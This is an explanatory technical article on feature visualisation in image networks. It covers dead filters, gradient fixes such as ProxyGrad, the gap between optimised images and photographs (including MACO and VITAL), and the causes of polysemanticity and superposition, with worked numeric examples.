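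If the program starts from a single unaltered photograph and the filter's output for that photograph is positive, the filter is certainly alive, but running the network on the photograph shows this before the search begins.

No starting image can activate some filters. Jacquemod's example is a filter beyond the first layer whose weights and bias are all negative. Its inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, so it is dead on every dataset, like the edge filter after its large update. The limit of 100 attempts keeps the program from searching forever.

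### Maximising the pre-activation

The most direct way to fix a stall is to remove the chosen filter's ReLU from the objective. In tf-keras-vis, a visualisation library for Keras, users must replace the layer's activation function with a linear one, according to *Visualizing Conv filters using ActivationMaximization* in its documentation. The objectives in the tutorial for Lucid, the library that Olah and colleagues published with their 2017 article, likewise refer to a layer before its ReLU.

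This restores the gradient at the filter itself, but loses information about whether the filter can respond. The bias can determine whether the filter is alive, but it is a constant, so it drops out of the gradient of the pre-activation and the search takes the same path whatever its value. If filter A had a bias of +0.2, it would respond to every natural image, and the search would still produce the picture (1, 0).

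A filter can have a clear picture even if it cannot respond to any image, including its own optimised one. With a bias of −1.2, filter A would again end at (1, 0), but its pre-activation there would be −0.2, so it would be dead on every possible image. A user can catch this case by checking whether the final pre-activation is positive.

A high final score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In Lucid's tutorial, the same GoogLeNet filter reaches a score of 2,420 when the search runs without random transformations of the image, 1,853 with small random shifts, and 1,196 with a fuller set of transformations. These scores don't show how strongly photographs activate the filter, if at all.

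### Changing the gradient

Maximising the pre-activation removes only the last ReLU from the calculation. The gradient still has to pass back through the earlier layers, and it is lost wherever a filter there outputs zero. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, show this with a simple function that applies a ReLU to each pixel, valued from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and adds up the results. The best image is all white, but pixels that start below zero get no gradient and never change, so the search returns an image that is white only in places.

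Lucid includes a remedy called the redirected ReLU, which the PyTorch library Visual reimplements. It changes only the backward pass. The code first computes the ordinary gradient through a ReLU layer. If that gradient is zero at every filter and position for an image, the code substitutes one that also passes through inactive elements, except where it would push them further below zero. Visual allows this substitution only for the first 16 steps, then returns to the ordinary ReLU.

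This can restart a stalled search, but it may work for a dead filter and fail for a live one. Suppose a program applies it to the two-pixel filters from the grey start, maximising the output after the ReLU with a step size of 0.01. Filter A's pre-activation rises by 0.02 per step and reaches zero after ten steps, so the ordinary gradient takes over and the search continues to (1, 0). Filter B's pre-activation rises equally fast but starts lower. After 16 steps it is still −0.18, and the search stalls permanently at an even grey of 0.66. The program therefore produces a vivid picture for A, the dead filter, and a blank one for B, the live filter. With a step size of 0.1, neither picture would be blank.

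Linse and colleagues propose ProxyGrad, a method that changes the gradient throughout the search. The original network computes the outputs, while a copy with the same weights computes the gradient, using a small positive slope in place of the ReLU's zero slope for negative values. They tested it on the class outputs of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Without other constraints on the image, ProxyGrad raised the average response from about 40 to about 50 after 10 steps, and from about 300 to about 330 after 500 steps. Class outputs have no ReLU of their own, so the improvement came from the layers below. When the network used the small slope to compute the outputs as well as the gradient, the resulting images tended to activate the original network less than those from an ordinary search, presumably because the altered network was no longer quite the one under study.

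With a slope of 0.3, well above the best range, ProxyGrad produced something like animal faces for the class "poncho" and for other classes unrelated to animals. Linse and colleagues speculate that a part of the network that processes faces dominates the altered gradient. If so, a method that fixes a stalled search can also add content that has little to do with the chosen unit.

Their experiments also show that a search can move from its starting point and still end at a poor local maximum. In one example with a single pixel, the function has a value of 0.98 at white and 0.1 at black, with a dip in between. A search that starts on the dark side of the dip climbs to black and stops there, so the program returns a black pixel even though the best one is white.

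Redirected ReLUs and ProxyGrad both help the search leave a region where the filter outputs zero. Neither method restricts the search to images that resemble photographs, so it can find an image that activates a dead filter even though no photograph does. Even for live filters, the optimised image often differs greatly from any photograph, as the next section discusses.

### Running the dataset through the network

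The direct way to find out whether a filter is alive is to run every image in the chosen dataset through the network and record the filter's highest pre-activation at any position. Anyone who reports a filter as dead should also state the number of images and the threshold.

Jacquemod used a version of this test to look for dead filters. For each filter in a layer, a stacked bar chart shows the highest response to each of 20 random validation images. Filters without a bar are candidates for removal or retraining. Jacquemod found that some live filters looked dead with 10 images, but 20 images gave the same inactive filters as the full collection, which included rotated and flipped copies.

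That result depends on the data. The images were frames from X-ray videos of the heart, and they resemble each other far more than ImageNet photographs do. By the rule given earlier, if a filter responds to none of 20 images, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it responds to fewer than about 15% of images. A filter for a particular breed of dog would easily be mistaken for a dead one if it were tested on 20 random ImageNet photographs.

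The program must also preprocess the images the same way as in training. If it scaled the pixels in the two-pixel example to the range 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1, filter B's pre-activation would never rise above −0.5, so the filter would look dead even though it is live.

The test usually takes less computation than making the pictures. Testing every filter in the network on 50,000 images takes 50,000 forward passes. Making one picture for each of 512 filters, with the 2,560 steps that Olah and colleagues used, takes about 1.3 million forward passes and as many backward passes.

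The highest pre-activation is worth recording even for a dead filter, because it shows how close the filter came to responding. It also provides a scale for judging the filter's output on the optimised image. Filter A outputs 0.8 on the optimised image and zero on every natural image. For filter B, the optimised image and the brightest natural image are the same, and the output on it is 0.5.

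## Why the strongest input is rarely a natural image

Filter B's optimised image matches a natural image, but the optimised image for a live filter in a real network seldom resembles a photograph. It may also show something that has little effect on the filter's responses to photographs.

### A search through every possible image

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. If each can take 256 values, photographs make up a vanishingly small share of the possible images, and nearly all the rest look like static. Training corrects the network only on photographs, so a filter's responses to other images are largely unconstrained. A search for the strongest input that starts from noise begins among these other images and moves towards photographs only if that raises the response.

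Photographs are among the possible images, so the highest response to any image is at least as high as the highest response to a photograph. It can be far higher. Suppose a filter covers a grey patch of 100 × 100 pixels, with values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and has no bias. Its weights are the sum of two patterns. One is broad, with +0.01 at every pixel in the left half and −0.01 in the right half. The other is a checkerboard that alternates between +0.02 and −0.02 from pixel to pixel. If a patch contains the broad pattern at strength $b$ and the checkerboard at strength $c$, the pre-activation is

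$$z = 100\,b + 200\,c.$$

The checkerboard has the larger weights, in line with the hypothesis of Yosinski and colleagues about fine detail. Suppose that among all patches from photographs, the one that activates the filter most has $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.01$. Its pre-activation is 52, of which the broad pattern contributes 50, so on photographs the filter responds almost entirely to patches being brighter on the left. But a search over all images ends at a full-strength checkerboard, with $b = 0$, $c = 1$ and a response of 200. This image does activate the filter most, but it is misleading about what the filter does with photographs because it contains none of the broad pattern.

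Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem in terms of probability. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of meeting $x$ as a natural image, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the network assigns to class $y$ when it processes $x$. A typical image of the class would be one that maximises

$$\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x).$$

Plain activation maximisation leaves out the second term, which amounts to treating all images as equally likely. The constraints described earlier are rough substitutes for that term. A total variation penalty, for example, assigns higher probability to smooth images than to noisy ones, but many smooth images look nothing like photographs.

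Starting from a photograph doesn't solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues mention an image that differs only slightly from a photograph of a school bus, yet a network labels it "ostrich". Such images, called adversarial examples, can be very close to a photograph in their pixel values, but the network responds to them quite differently.

### How large the gap is

Bladon and Bent produced a grey face image whose predicted response in their model of the brain was about four times that of a photograph. When they repeated the search in colour, the predicted response barely changed, from 0.339 to 0.343, but a fine pink and turquoise texture covered the face. They believe the texture contributed to the response. If so, two images can produce almost the same response for partly different reasons, and a researcher cannot identify those reasons from the response value alone.

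Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, measured larger gaps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Unlike a classifier, this network generates images, which it does by removing noise in many small steps called time-steps. Their search also changed a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. They maximised single channels in one layer and features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's activity as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

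| Unit | Highest response in the search | Response in normal operation | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | 14.3 | 3–5 | Mixed animal parts and fur |
| Channel 1214 | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 | Butterfly shapes at one time-step, noise at two others |
| Autoencoder feature 9984 | 10.6 | Maximum of 3–4 | Diagonal strokes at every time-step |

Szokalski and Modrzejewski call the peaks for the two channels "adversarial maxima". The autoencoder feature also went far beyond its normal range, but its images are easy to interpret. The dataset images that activate it show different things, but all have a diagonal composition. A large gap therefore doesn't make a picture useless. These are hand-picked cases that the researchers judged by eye, so they can't show how often a large gap goes with a readable picture.

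In some networks, photographs activate units more strongly than optimised images do. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) visualised 90 inner units of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and compared the responses with those to the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. Responses to images made with the standard Fourier method were weaker by 0.81 on average, and an optimised image beat a photograph in only about 31% of pairings. The unrestricted maximum must be at least as high as the response to any photograph, so these searches evidently stopped well short of it. Random transformations of the image probably contribute to the shortfall, since they also lowered the final score in Lucid's tutorial.

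The size of the gap also depends on the network's training. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found a large gap in an ordinary ResNet-50. The gap was smaller in a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples, in which each pixel may change by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. For some units in that network, a few photographs produced slightly stronger responses than the optimised image. This fits the idea that the gap comes from responses that ordinary training doesn't constrain. However, the robust network's optimised images still looked clearly different from photographs.

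### Whether the network processes both kinds of image alike

An optimised image might activate the output unit for "cat" through the same inner filters as a photograph of a cat, or through quite different ones. If the filters are different, the image would reveal little about how the network recognises cats, however strong the response. Geirhos and colleagues devised a "sanity check" to test this. They applied it to the output units of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) because each output unit has a known class, whereas nobody can say in advance which photographs are the right ones for a filter in the middle of the network.

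1. They chose 10 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random and made 10 optimised images for each, following the recipe that Olah and colleagues published in 2017.
2. They ran these images through the network, along with photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.
3. For a pair of images, they compared the activations in each of 138 layers and sub-layers using Spearman's rank correlation. This replaces the activations in a layer by their ranks, from weakest to strongest, and measures how well the two rankings agree.
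4. They calculated two baselines in the same way, one from pairs of photographs of the same class and one from pairs of different classes.

The baselines set the scale. If $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{diff}}$ are the average correlations for the two kinds of photograph pair, and $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the average correlation between photographs and optimised images of the same class, the score for a layer is

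$$s = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The score is 1 if an optimised image resembles a photograph of its class as much as another photograph of that class does, and 0 if the resemblance is only as close as that of a photograph from a different class. In an invented example, photographs have a correlation of 0.30 within a class and 0.20 between classes, and optimised images have a correlation of 0.21 with photographs of their class, so the score is 0.1.

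The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for an optimised cat resembled those for a photographed cat hardly more than the activations for a photographed pizza did. The score rose only in the last third. Using Pearson correlation or cosine similarity instead produced the same pattern.

The full set of rank correlations would have taken about 1,800 years to compute, so Geirhos and colleagues calculated only some of them, including every hundredth pair of photographs from different classes. They also averaged the curve for optimised images over seven neighbouring layers, so it does not show exactly where the similarity begins to rise.

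Low scores in the earliest layers are not very surprising, since these layers detect edges and colours, and an optimised image could reasonably have different edges from a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but consider the middle layers more informative because Olah and colleagues had described filters there as responding to parts of objects. The rise in the last layers is partly a result of the method. The search maximises the output for "cat", so the layers just before that output are bound to respond more as they do to a cat photograph.

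The test may also give a lower score because it correlates responses position by position. The largest layer contains 802,816 values, which make up 64 response maps of 112 × 112 positions. A photograph usually shows one cat, often near the centre, whereas an optimised image may contain cat faces all over. The two could activate the same filters at different positions and still have a low correlation. Photographs of cats vary in layout too, but probably less. Comparing each filter's average response over its map would help to separate differences in layout from differences in which filters respond.

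A reviewer asked whether optimised images failed the check only because they were unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections had activations much more similar to each other than those of optimised images were to those of ImageNet photographs. If unfamiliarity alone caused the mismatch, the activations of these same-class photographs should have been dissimilar too.

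Geirhos and colleagues conclude that either unfamiliarity plays no role or the optimised images are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. The second seems likely, since NINCO contains only photographs. The control also compares NINCO photographs with each other, so both images in a pair are unfamiliar in similar ways, whereas the original test compares a familiar image with an unfamiliar one. A very large difference from photographs would explain the low scores, but it would not make the optimised images more reliable as guides to photographs.

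Geirhos and colleagues themselves stress that passing the check would not prove a picture reliable. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass could pass the check, yet viewers would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. They also acknowledge that other networks might produce different results. From this evidence they draw the broad conclusion that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The check itself covers ten output units of one network and one recipe, and no inner filters. (The theorems in the same paper, which a later section covers, do not depend on the choice of network.)

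Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images change completely while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same.

### MACO: fixing the strength of each wave

If the search strays from natural images, an obvious remedy is to keep it closer to them. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) developed a constraint for this purpose, called MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They had first studied the images that the usual Fourier method produces for a vision transformer, making ten for each of the 1,000 output units and measuring the strength of the broad and fine waves in them. On average, the fine waves were much stronger than in ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not find this excess in older networks such as VGG.

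In a Fourier description, every wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. The usual method lets the search change both. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of photographs, and the search can change only the phases:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|, \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big].$$

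Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $D$ is the set of photographs and $\tau$ is a random change to the image. MACO uses only two kinds of random change, cropping and added noise, while the 2017 recipe needs many more. MACO also has no penalty term whose weight the user must choose. Fel and colleagues justify optimising only the phase by experiments on human vision, in which people recognise objects mainly by phase.

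The filter with two patterns shows why this can help. If the program fixes the broad pattern at a strength of 0.5 and the checkerboard at 0.01, it can choose only the sign of each. The best image then produces a response of 52, the same as the best photograph, and clearly shows the broad pattern.

MACO's constraint excludes images with too much fine detail but allows many other unnatural ones. For example, an image with average magnitudes and random phases looks like a cloudy texture, not a photograph. Fel and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the constraint ensures that the images lie in the space of natural images, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the claim.

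Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and a method that works directly on pixels, using several scores for how closely the images for a class resemble real ones. They report that MACO was significantly better and made pictures of large modern networks usable. Görgün and colleagues later found a smaller advantage. On the 90 inner units of ResNet-50, MACO's images fell below the top photographs by 0.97 on average, a little further than the Fourier method's images. MACO searches a smaller set of images, so some loss of strength is to be expected.

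### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, the method that Görgün and colleagues propose, searches for an image whose activations in several layers resemble those of selected photographs. Unlike activation maximisation, it does not reward a stronger response from the chosen unit.

1. The program collects 50 reference images. For an output unit, these are random training photographs of the class. For an inner filter, they are the patches with the highest average response, each from a different photograph.
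2. It runs the reference images through the network. For each channel, it sorts the values in the response map by size, then averages the sorted lists over the 50 images.
3. It sorts the values for the image under construction in the same way and changes the pixels to bring them closer to the averaged list.

Suppose a channel's map has only four positions, and two reference images produce the sorted lists (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 1, 1, 3). Their average is (0, 0.5, 1, 4). If the image under construction has the values 6, 2, 5 and 4 at the four positions, the program pulls them towards 4, 0, 1 and 0.5. Only one position can stay high, so the image does not fill up with copies of the same pattern. Because sorting discards the positions, the program does not constrain where the pattern appears.

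For an inner filter, the program also multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the filter's response. Without this step, a filter for birds' beaks might produce a picture with grass in it, because many photographs of birds contain grass.

Görgün and colleagues tested the class images in three ways. They counted how often the network under study assigned an image to the intended class, and how often CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, did the same. They also calculated the FID, which measures how far a set of images is from photographs in terms of a network's features. A lower FID means the images are closer to photographs. The table gives results for two convolutional classifiers and a transformer, using ResNet-50 features for the FID.

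| Network | Method | Intended class, same network | Intended class, CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| ResNet-50 | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| ResNet-50 | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| DenseNet-121 | Fourier | 15.5% | 4.9% | 410 |
| DenseNet-121 | MACO | 9.2% | 9.3% | 419 |
| DenseNet-121 | VITAL | 99.9% | 58.7% | 79 |
| ViT-L-16 | Fourier | 25.3% | 1.7% | 448 |
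| ViT-L-16 | MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% | 372 |
| ViT-L-16 | VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% | 128 |

The Fourier method and MACO maximise the raw score for the target class, but the first column of results shows that the network usually gives a higher score to another class. ResNet-50 classified a MACO image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with "coral reef" in second place. Raising one score can raise others even more, as happened with the two antelopes.

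Görgün and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and the results depend heavily on the settings they chose. When they made MACO's images at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels instead of 224 × 224, the accuracy for ResNet-50 fell from 29.4% to 2.1%. Someone more familiar with MACO might therefore get higher accuracy from it.

VITAL's near-perfect accuracy is partly due to its design, because the network will very probably classify an image as a tiger if its activations have the same distribution as those of tiger photographs. The same applies to the FID, which Görgün and colleagues acknowledge is aligned with their objective. The CLIP results are better evidence that the images are recognisable, because CLIP plays no part in making them. CLIP's accuracy was 69.1% on photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, only slightly higher than on VITAL's images. Participants in a 58-person study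 also preferred VITAL's images to those of the other methods, but neither result shows that the images faithfully represent what the network uses to recognise a class.

On the 90 inner units, VITAL's images produced slightly stronger responses than the top photographs, by 0.16 on average. The more realistic images also activated the units more, although VITAL does not maximise the response. This is possibly because the reference patches already activate the unit strongly and so guide the search towards a good region from the start, whereas the other searches begin from noise and stop at a poor local peak.

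The method still has trouble with complex scenes, such as those for "vacuum cleaner" and "ambulance", and its image of a Persian cat has an unrealistic structure. For one of the transformers, it produced no clear image of a scorpion or a water snake.

### When the constraint supplies the content

The more a method constrains images to look realistic, the more of what the viewer sees may come from the method rather than the unit. A strong enough constraint could produce the same attractive picture for every unit.

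MACO can add content even though it uses no generator. Suppose a filter has the checkerboard weights from the earlier example but no broad pattern, so that its pre-activation is $200c$. MACO fixes the strength of the broad pattern at 0.5, so the image still includes it. The checkerboard, the only pattern that affects the filter, has a strength of 0.01 and is almost invisible. The viewer sees a patch that is light on one side and dark on the other, and which side is light depends only on the random start. MACO also maps the areas that most affected the response during the search and hides the rest of the image, but the map would not help here because the checkerboard affects the response equally everywhere.

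With VITAL, the added content comes from the reference photographs. For an output unit, the standard version matches all the activations, including those that don't influence the class. Görgün and colleagues also tried adding relevance estimates here. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the standard version shows the whole mushroom, but the version with relevance shows little more than the cap and its colouring. They interpret this as a trade-off between images that people understand easily and those that are faithful to the network's reasoning. The faithfulness of the version with relevance depends on the estimates being correct.

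The choice of photographs also limits what VITAL can show. If a filter responds to something that none of the 50 reference patches contain, nothing in the procedure favours including it in the image. A dead filter's response to every patch is zero, so the choice of references would be arbitrary.

A good starting image can supply content in the same way. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's searches collapsed into noise unless they began with an image that the diffusion model had generated with the chosen feature amplified. For one autoencoder feature, the search produced human figures at two time-steps, with responses of 6.7 and 3.4. At the third, the response reached only 1.8, and the search produced plain images that resembled the starting image. Anyone who saw only these images might think the feature responds to content that came from the starting image.

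The objection applies most strongly to learned generators, which Fel and colleagues left out of their comparison because they would inevitably score well on realism. Nguyen and colleagues defend their own generator by reporting that it can also produce blurry and cut-up images, so it doesn't turn everything into a normal photograph.

Nguyen and colleagues also describe a case in which the generator left out something a viewer would expect. They searched for images that would make a captioning network, which describes pictures in words, produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search returned branches and trees without any birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still described a bird. The edited photograph, rather than the realism of the optimised images, confirmed the fault in the network that those images had pointed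 to.

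## Why one filter responds to several features

A filter that responds to two very different photographs may have learned one feature or several. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a cat's face. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition, so the number of features a filter responds to depends partly on what one counts as a single feature.

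### Four explanations for varied photographs

The photographs may differ only in something that has little effect on the filter's maximum response. This is called invariance, and the standard example is position. If a dog's face moves from the left of a photograph to the right, the high value in the response map moves with it, and the map's maximum barely changes. *Curve Detectors*, a study of filters in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, tests for invariance with synthetic images, which let a researcher change one property at a time.

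A multifaceted unit responds to one concept that has several visually different forms, or facets. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) describe the output unit for "grocery store" in a close relative of AlexNet. It responds to rows of fruit and vegetables, to a scene with a cashier and to the front of a shop seen from the car park. The unit learns to respond to all of these because they carry the same label in training. Some facets overlap with other classes. The network ranked "custard apple" first for one of the synthetic images made for this unit and "fig" first for another, with "grocery store" second both times.

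Nguyen and colleagues also examined hidden units, grouping the 1,000 validation images or patches that activated each unit most. In the first two convolutional layers, a unit's facets looked much the same. From the third layer on, they differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in content, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a distant view of two ostriches. The researchers judged these differences by eye. They also had to choose the number of groups in advance, so the method can't determine how many facets a unit has.

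A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example, from *Zoom In* (2020), is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Responding to both faces and legs makes the unit multifaceted, since both are parts of a cat, but it is polysemantic because it also responds to cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reserves "polysemantic" for unrelated features, and points out that the 2016 paper on multifaceted units already contained an example of a polysemantic unit.

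Finally, the photographs may share a concept that the observer has not recognised. A comment on the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a network that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics finds that part of the network responds more when the system is warmer and also when two separate gases mix. The researcher thinks these causes are unrelated and concludes that this part of the network is polysemantic, although it tracks only entropy.

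### Evidence for or against a shared concept

The cat-and-car unit might detect a single property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, suggests testing this by checking whether other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, also activate the unit. The website reports that researchers have run such experiments on units like this one and that only cats and cars activated them, but it doesn't identify the experiments. A negative result would rule out only sleekness, and cats and cars might share some other property. The case for polysemanticity therefore gets stronger as more proposed properties fail, but it is never quite complete.

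A filter's weaker responses also help show whether it detects more than one feature. *Curve Detectors* sorted photographs by how strongly they activated a curve filter. The weak responses came from edges and angles, as expected from how the network detects curves, and the paper concluded that any second function would have to be rare. A polysemantic unit that detects both cats and cars should instead respond weakly to two separate groups of images, one of things slightly like cats and the other of things slightly like cars.

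The response can also be traced back to the previous layer. If cat photographs activate a filter through one set of earlier filters and car photographs through another, the filter combines at least two detectors. But this does not distinguish a polysemantic unit from a multifaceted one, since the grocery-store unit presumably also needs separate detectors for fruit and shop fronts. Later layers may be more informative. If some later filters respond only to the cats and others only to the cars, by drawing on additional filters that distinguish the two, the network uses cats and cars as separate features. If the unit's response has the same effect on every later filter whether a cat or a car caused it, a shared concept is more plausible.

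### Features that do not line up with filters

At a given position in the image, a layer with two filters produces two numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a plane with one axis for each filter. A layer with 512 filters needs 512 axes. Researchers commonly assume that a network represents a feature as a direction in this space, not necessarily along an axis, so that a stronger feature moves the point further in that direction.

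*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review by Shi, Li and colleagues, illustrates this with two features at right angles to each other but at 45° to the axes. Suppose a cat produces the outputs (0.71, 0.71) from two filters and a car produces (−0.71, 0.71). The second filter then responds equally to cats and cars. The layer has as many filters as features, and no information is lost, because rotating the axes by 45° recovers both features. The second filter looks polysemantic only because the features do not line up with the filters.

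A ReLU would turn the −0.71 into zero, and this recovery would no longer work. Because a ReLU acts on each filter separately, it creates some pressure during training to line up features with filters. Researchers say that a layer like this has a privileged basis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), another review, explains that nothing pushes features to line up with filters in a layer without a privileged basis, and that they may not line up even in a layer with one. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that this is because misalignment does most damage when two features occur together. If they rarely do, the pressure to line them up is weak, and regularisation or random noise in training can outweigh it.

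The same essay gives an example from arithmetic. A network that has to multiply two numbers can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4},$$

with some units that depend on $x+y$ and others that depend on $x-y$. A researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find a unit that responds when either is large, and may call it polysemantic. One could equally say that the unit has a single feature, $x+y$, which the researcher did not think of. The essay accepts that this is a matter of perspective, and doubts that misalignment explains the clearest cases, in which the concepts are almost certainly unrelated.

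### Superposition

A layer can also represent more features than it has filters. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so some of them overlap. This is superposition. The smallest interesting case, which Shi and colleagues work through, has three features in two dimensions at angles of 120° to each other. The features might be a cat face, a car front and a flower, stored in the outputs of two filters, A and B, before any ReLU:

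| Feature | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car front | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Flower | 0 | −1 |

Filter B responds equally to cat faces and car fronts. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the outputs of A and B by the two numbers in that feature's row, adds the products and applies a ReLU. If only a cat face is present, the sum is 1 for the cat face and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The ReLU sets the negative sums to 0, so the next layer recovers all three features exactly.

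The method fails when features occur together:

| Present | Outputs of A and B | Cat face read as | Car front read as | Flower read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 0.87 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat face and car front | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are present, the next layer reads each at half its true strength. When all three are present, the outputs are the same as for an empty image, so no method could tell the two images apart from the outputs alone. This distortion, caused by overlapping directions, is called interference.

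Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each feature is independently present with probability $p$, at strength 1. The expected squared error, added up over the three features, is

$$1.5\,p^2 + 1.5\,p^3.$$

The alternative is to give two features a filter each and always guess the average for the third, which has an expected error of $p(1-p)$. If each feature is present in one image in a hundred, sharing gives an error of about 0.00015 and the alternative about 0.0099, about 65 times as much. Sharing is better only when $p$ is below one third, so superposition suits sparse features, those absent from most images. According to Shi and colleagues, small networks trained on sparse features learn this triangle, as well as pentagons and other regular shapes.

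*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the allocation with a number called capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets. For a feature with direction $w_i$ it is

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2},$$

where $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$ measures the overlap between two directions. In the triangle, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and the total can never exceed that number. In the simple network that the paper analyses, the most important features get a full dimension each and the least important get nothing. Features in between may share dimensions, but only if their values have heavy tails, with a kurtosis above 3, the figure for a normal distribution. For a feature that is either present or absent, this means being present in less than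 about 21% of inputs, or in more than 79%.

Overlaps can be much smaller in a layer with many filters. For example, 512 dimensions can hold 1,024 directions with no two overlapping by more than 0.045, compared with 0.5 in the triangle. For a fixed maximum overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of filters. This counts only the features a layer could store. A network can probably compute with far fewer, at least for the families of logical tasks for which Shi and colleagues report such limits.

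Superposition does not always make filters look polysemantic. Turning the triangle by 30° so that the cat face lies at (1, 0) moves the car front to (−0.5, 0.87) and the flower to (−0.5, −0.87), without changing the overlap between the features. Filter A now responds positively only to cat faces, and filter B only to car fronts. Anyone who looked only at the photographs that activate the two filters would conclude that each detects one thing, and would not suspect that the layer also stores flowers.

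### Incidental polysemanticity

A layer can end up with polysemantic units even when it has enough units to represent each feature separately. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and trace it to the random weights at the start of training.

Before training, each feature is slightly correlated with each unit by chance. Training strengthens these correlations. If training favours sparse activity, for example through a penalty on total activation, the unit with the strongest initial correlation tends to become the only one that represents the feature. Sometimes one unit has the strongest initial correlation with two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. If these rarely occur together, sharing the unit causes hardly any errors, so training puts little pressure on the network to separate them.

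The expected number of such accidents is easy to estimate. With $m$ units, two given features favour the same unit with probability $1/m$. In the model that Lecomte and colleagues studied, two features can share a unit only if one makes it positive and the other makes it negative, which happens half the time. With $n$ features, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of shared units is roughly

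$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features and 256 units, the formula gives 64. With 4,096 units, or 16 per feature, it still gives 4, and the result falls below 1 only with more than 16,000 units. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units, and the counts agreed well with the formula.

The model is a strong simplification because each input contains only one feature, so sharing a unit never causes an error. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing would cause errors that training could reduce by separating them. Lecomte and colleagues reply that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, which seems plausible for dogs and aeroplanes. A bigger problem for convolutional networks is that the features sharing a unit in the model have opposite signs. A filter with a ReLU would pass on only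 one of them, whereas the InceptionV1 unit responds positively to both cats and cars. The simplest version of the model therefore doesn't reproduce the classic example, although the idea of an accident at the start of training that is never corrected could still apply to it. Shi and colleagues note that the researchers also observed the effect in trained models.

### What a list of responses leaves open

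The three causes are compatible, and one network could contain all of them. They differ in how the features are arranged and in what a wider layer would change:

| Cause | Number of features | Arrangement | Likely effect of a wider layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that do not line up with filters | May be fewer than the filters | Can be at right angles, but not along the axes | None in particular |
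| Superposition | More than the filters | Directions overlap | Less sharing, if the number of features stays the same |
| Incidental polysemanticity | May be fewer than the filters | Two features on one filter while others are free | Fewer cases, in inverse proportion to the width |

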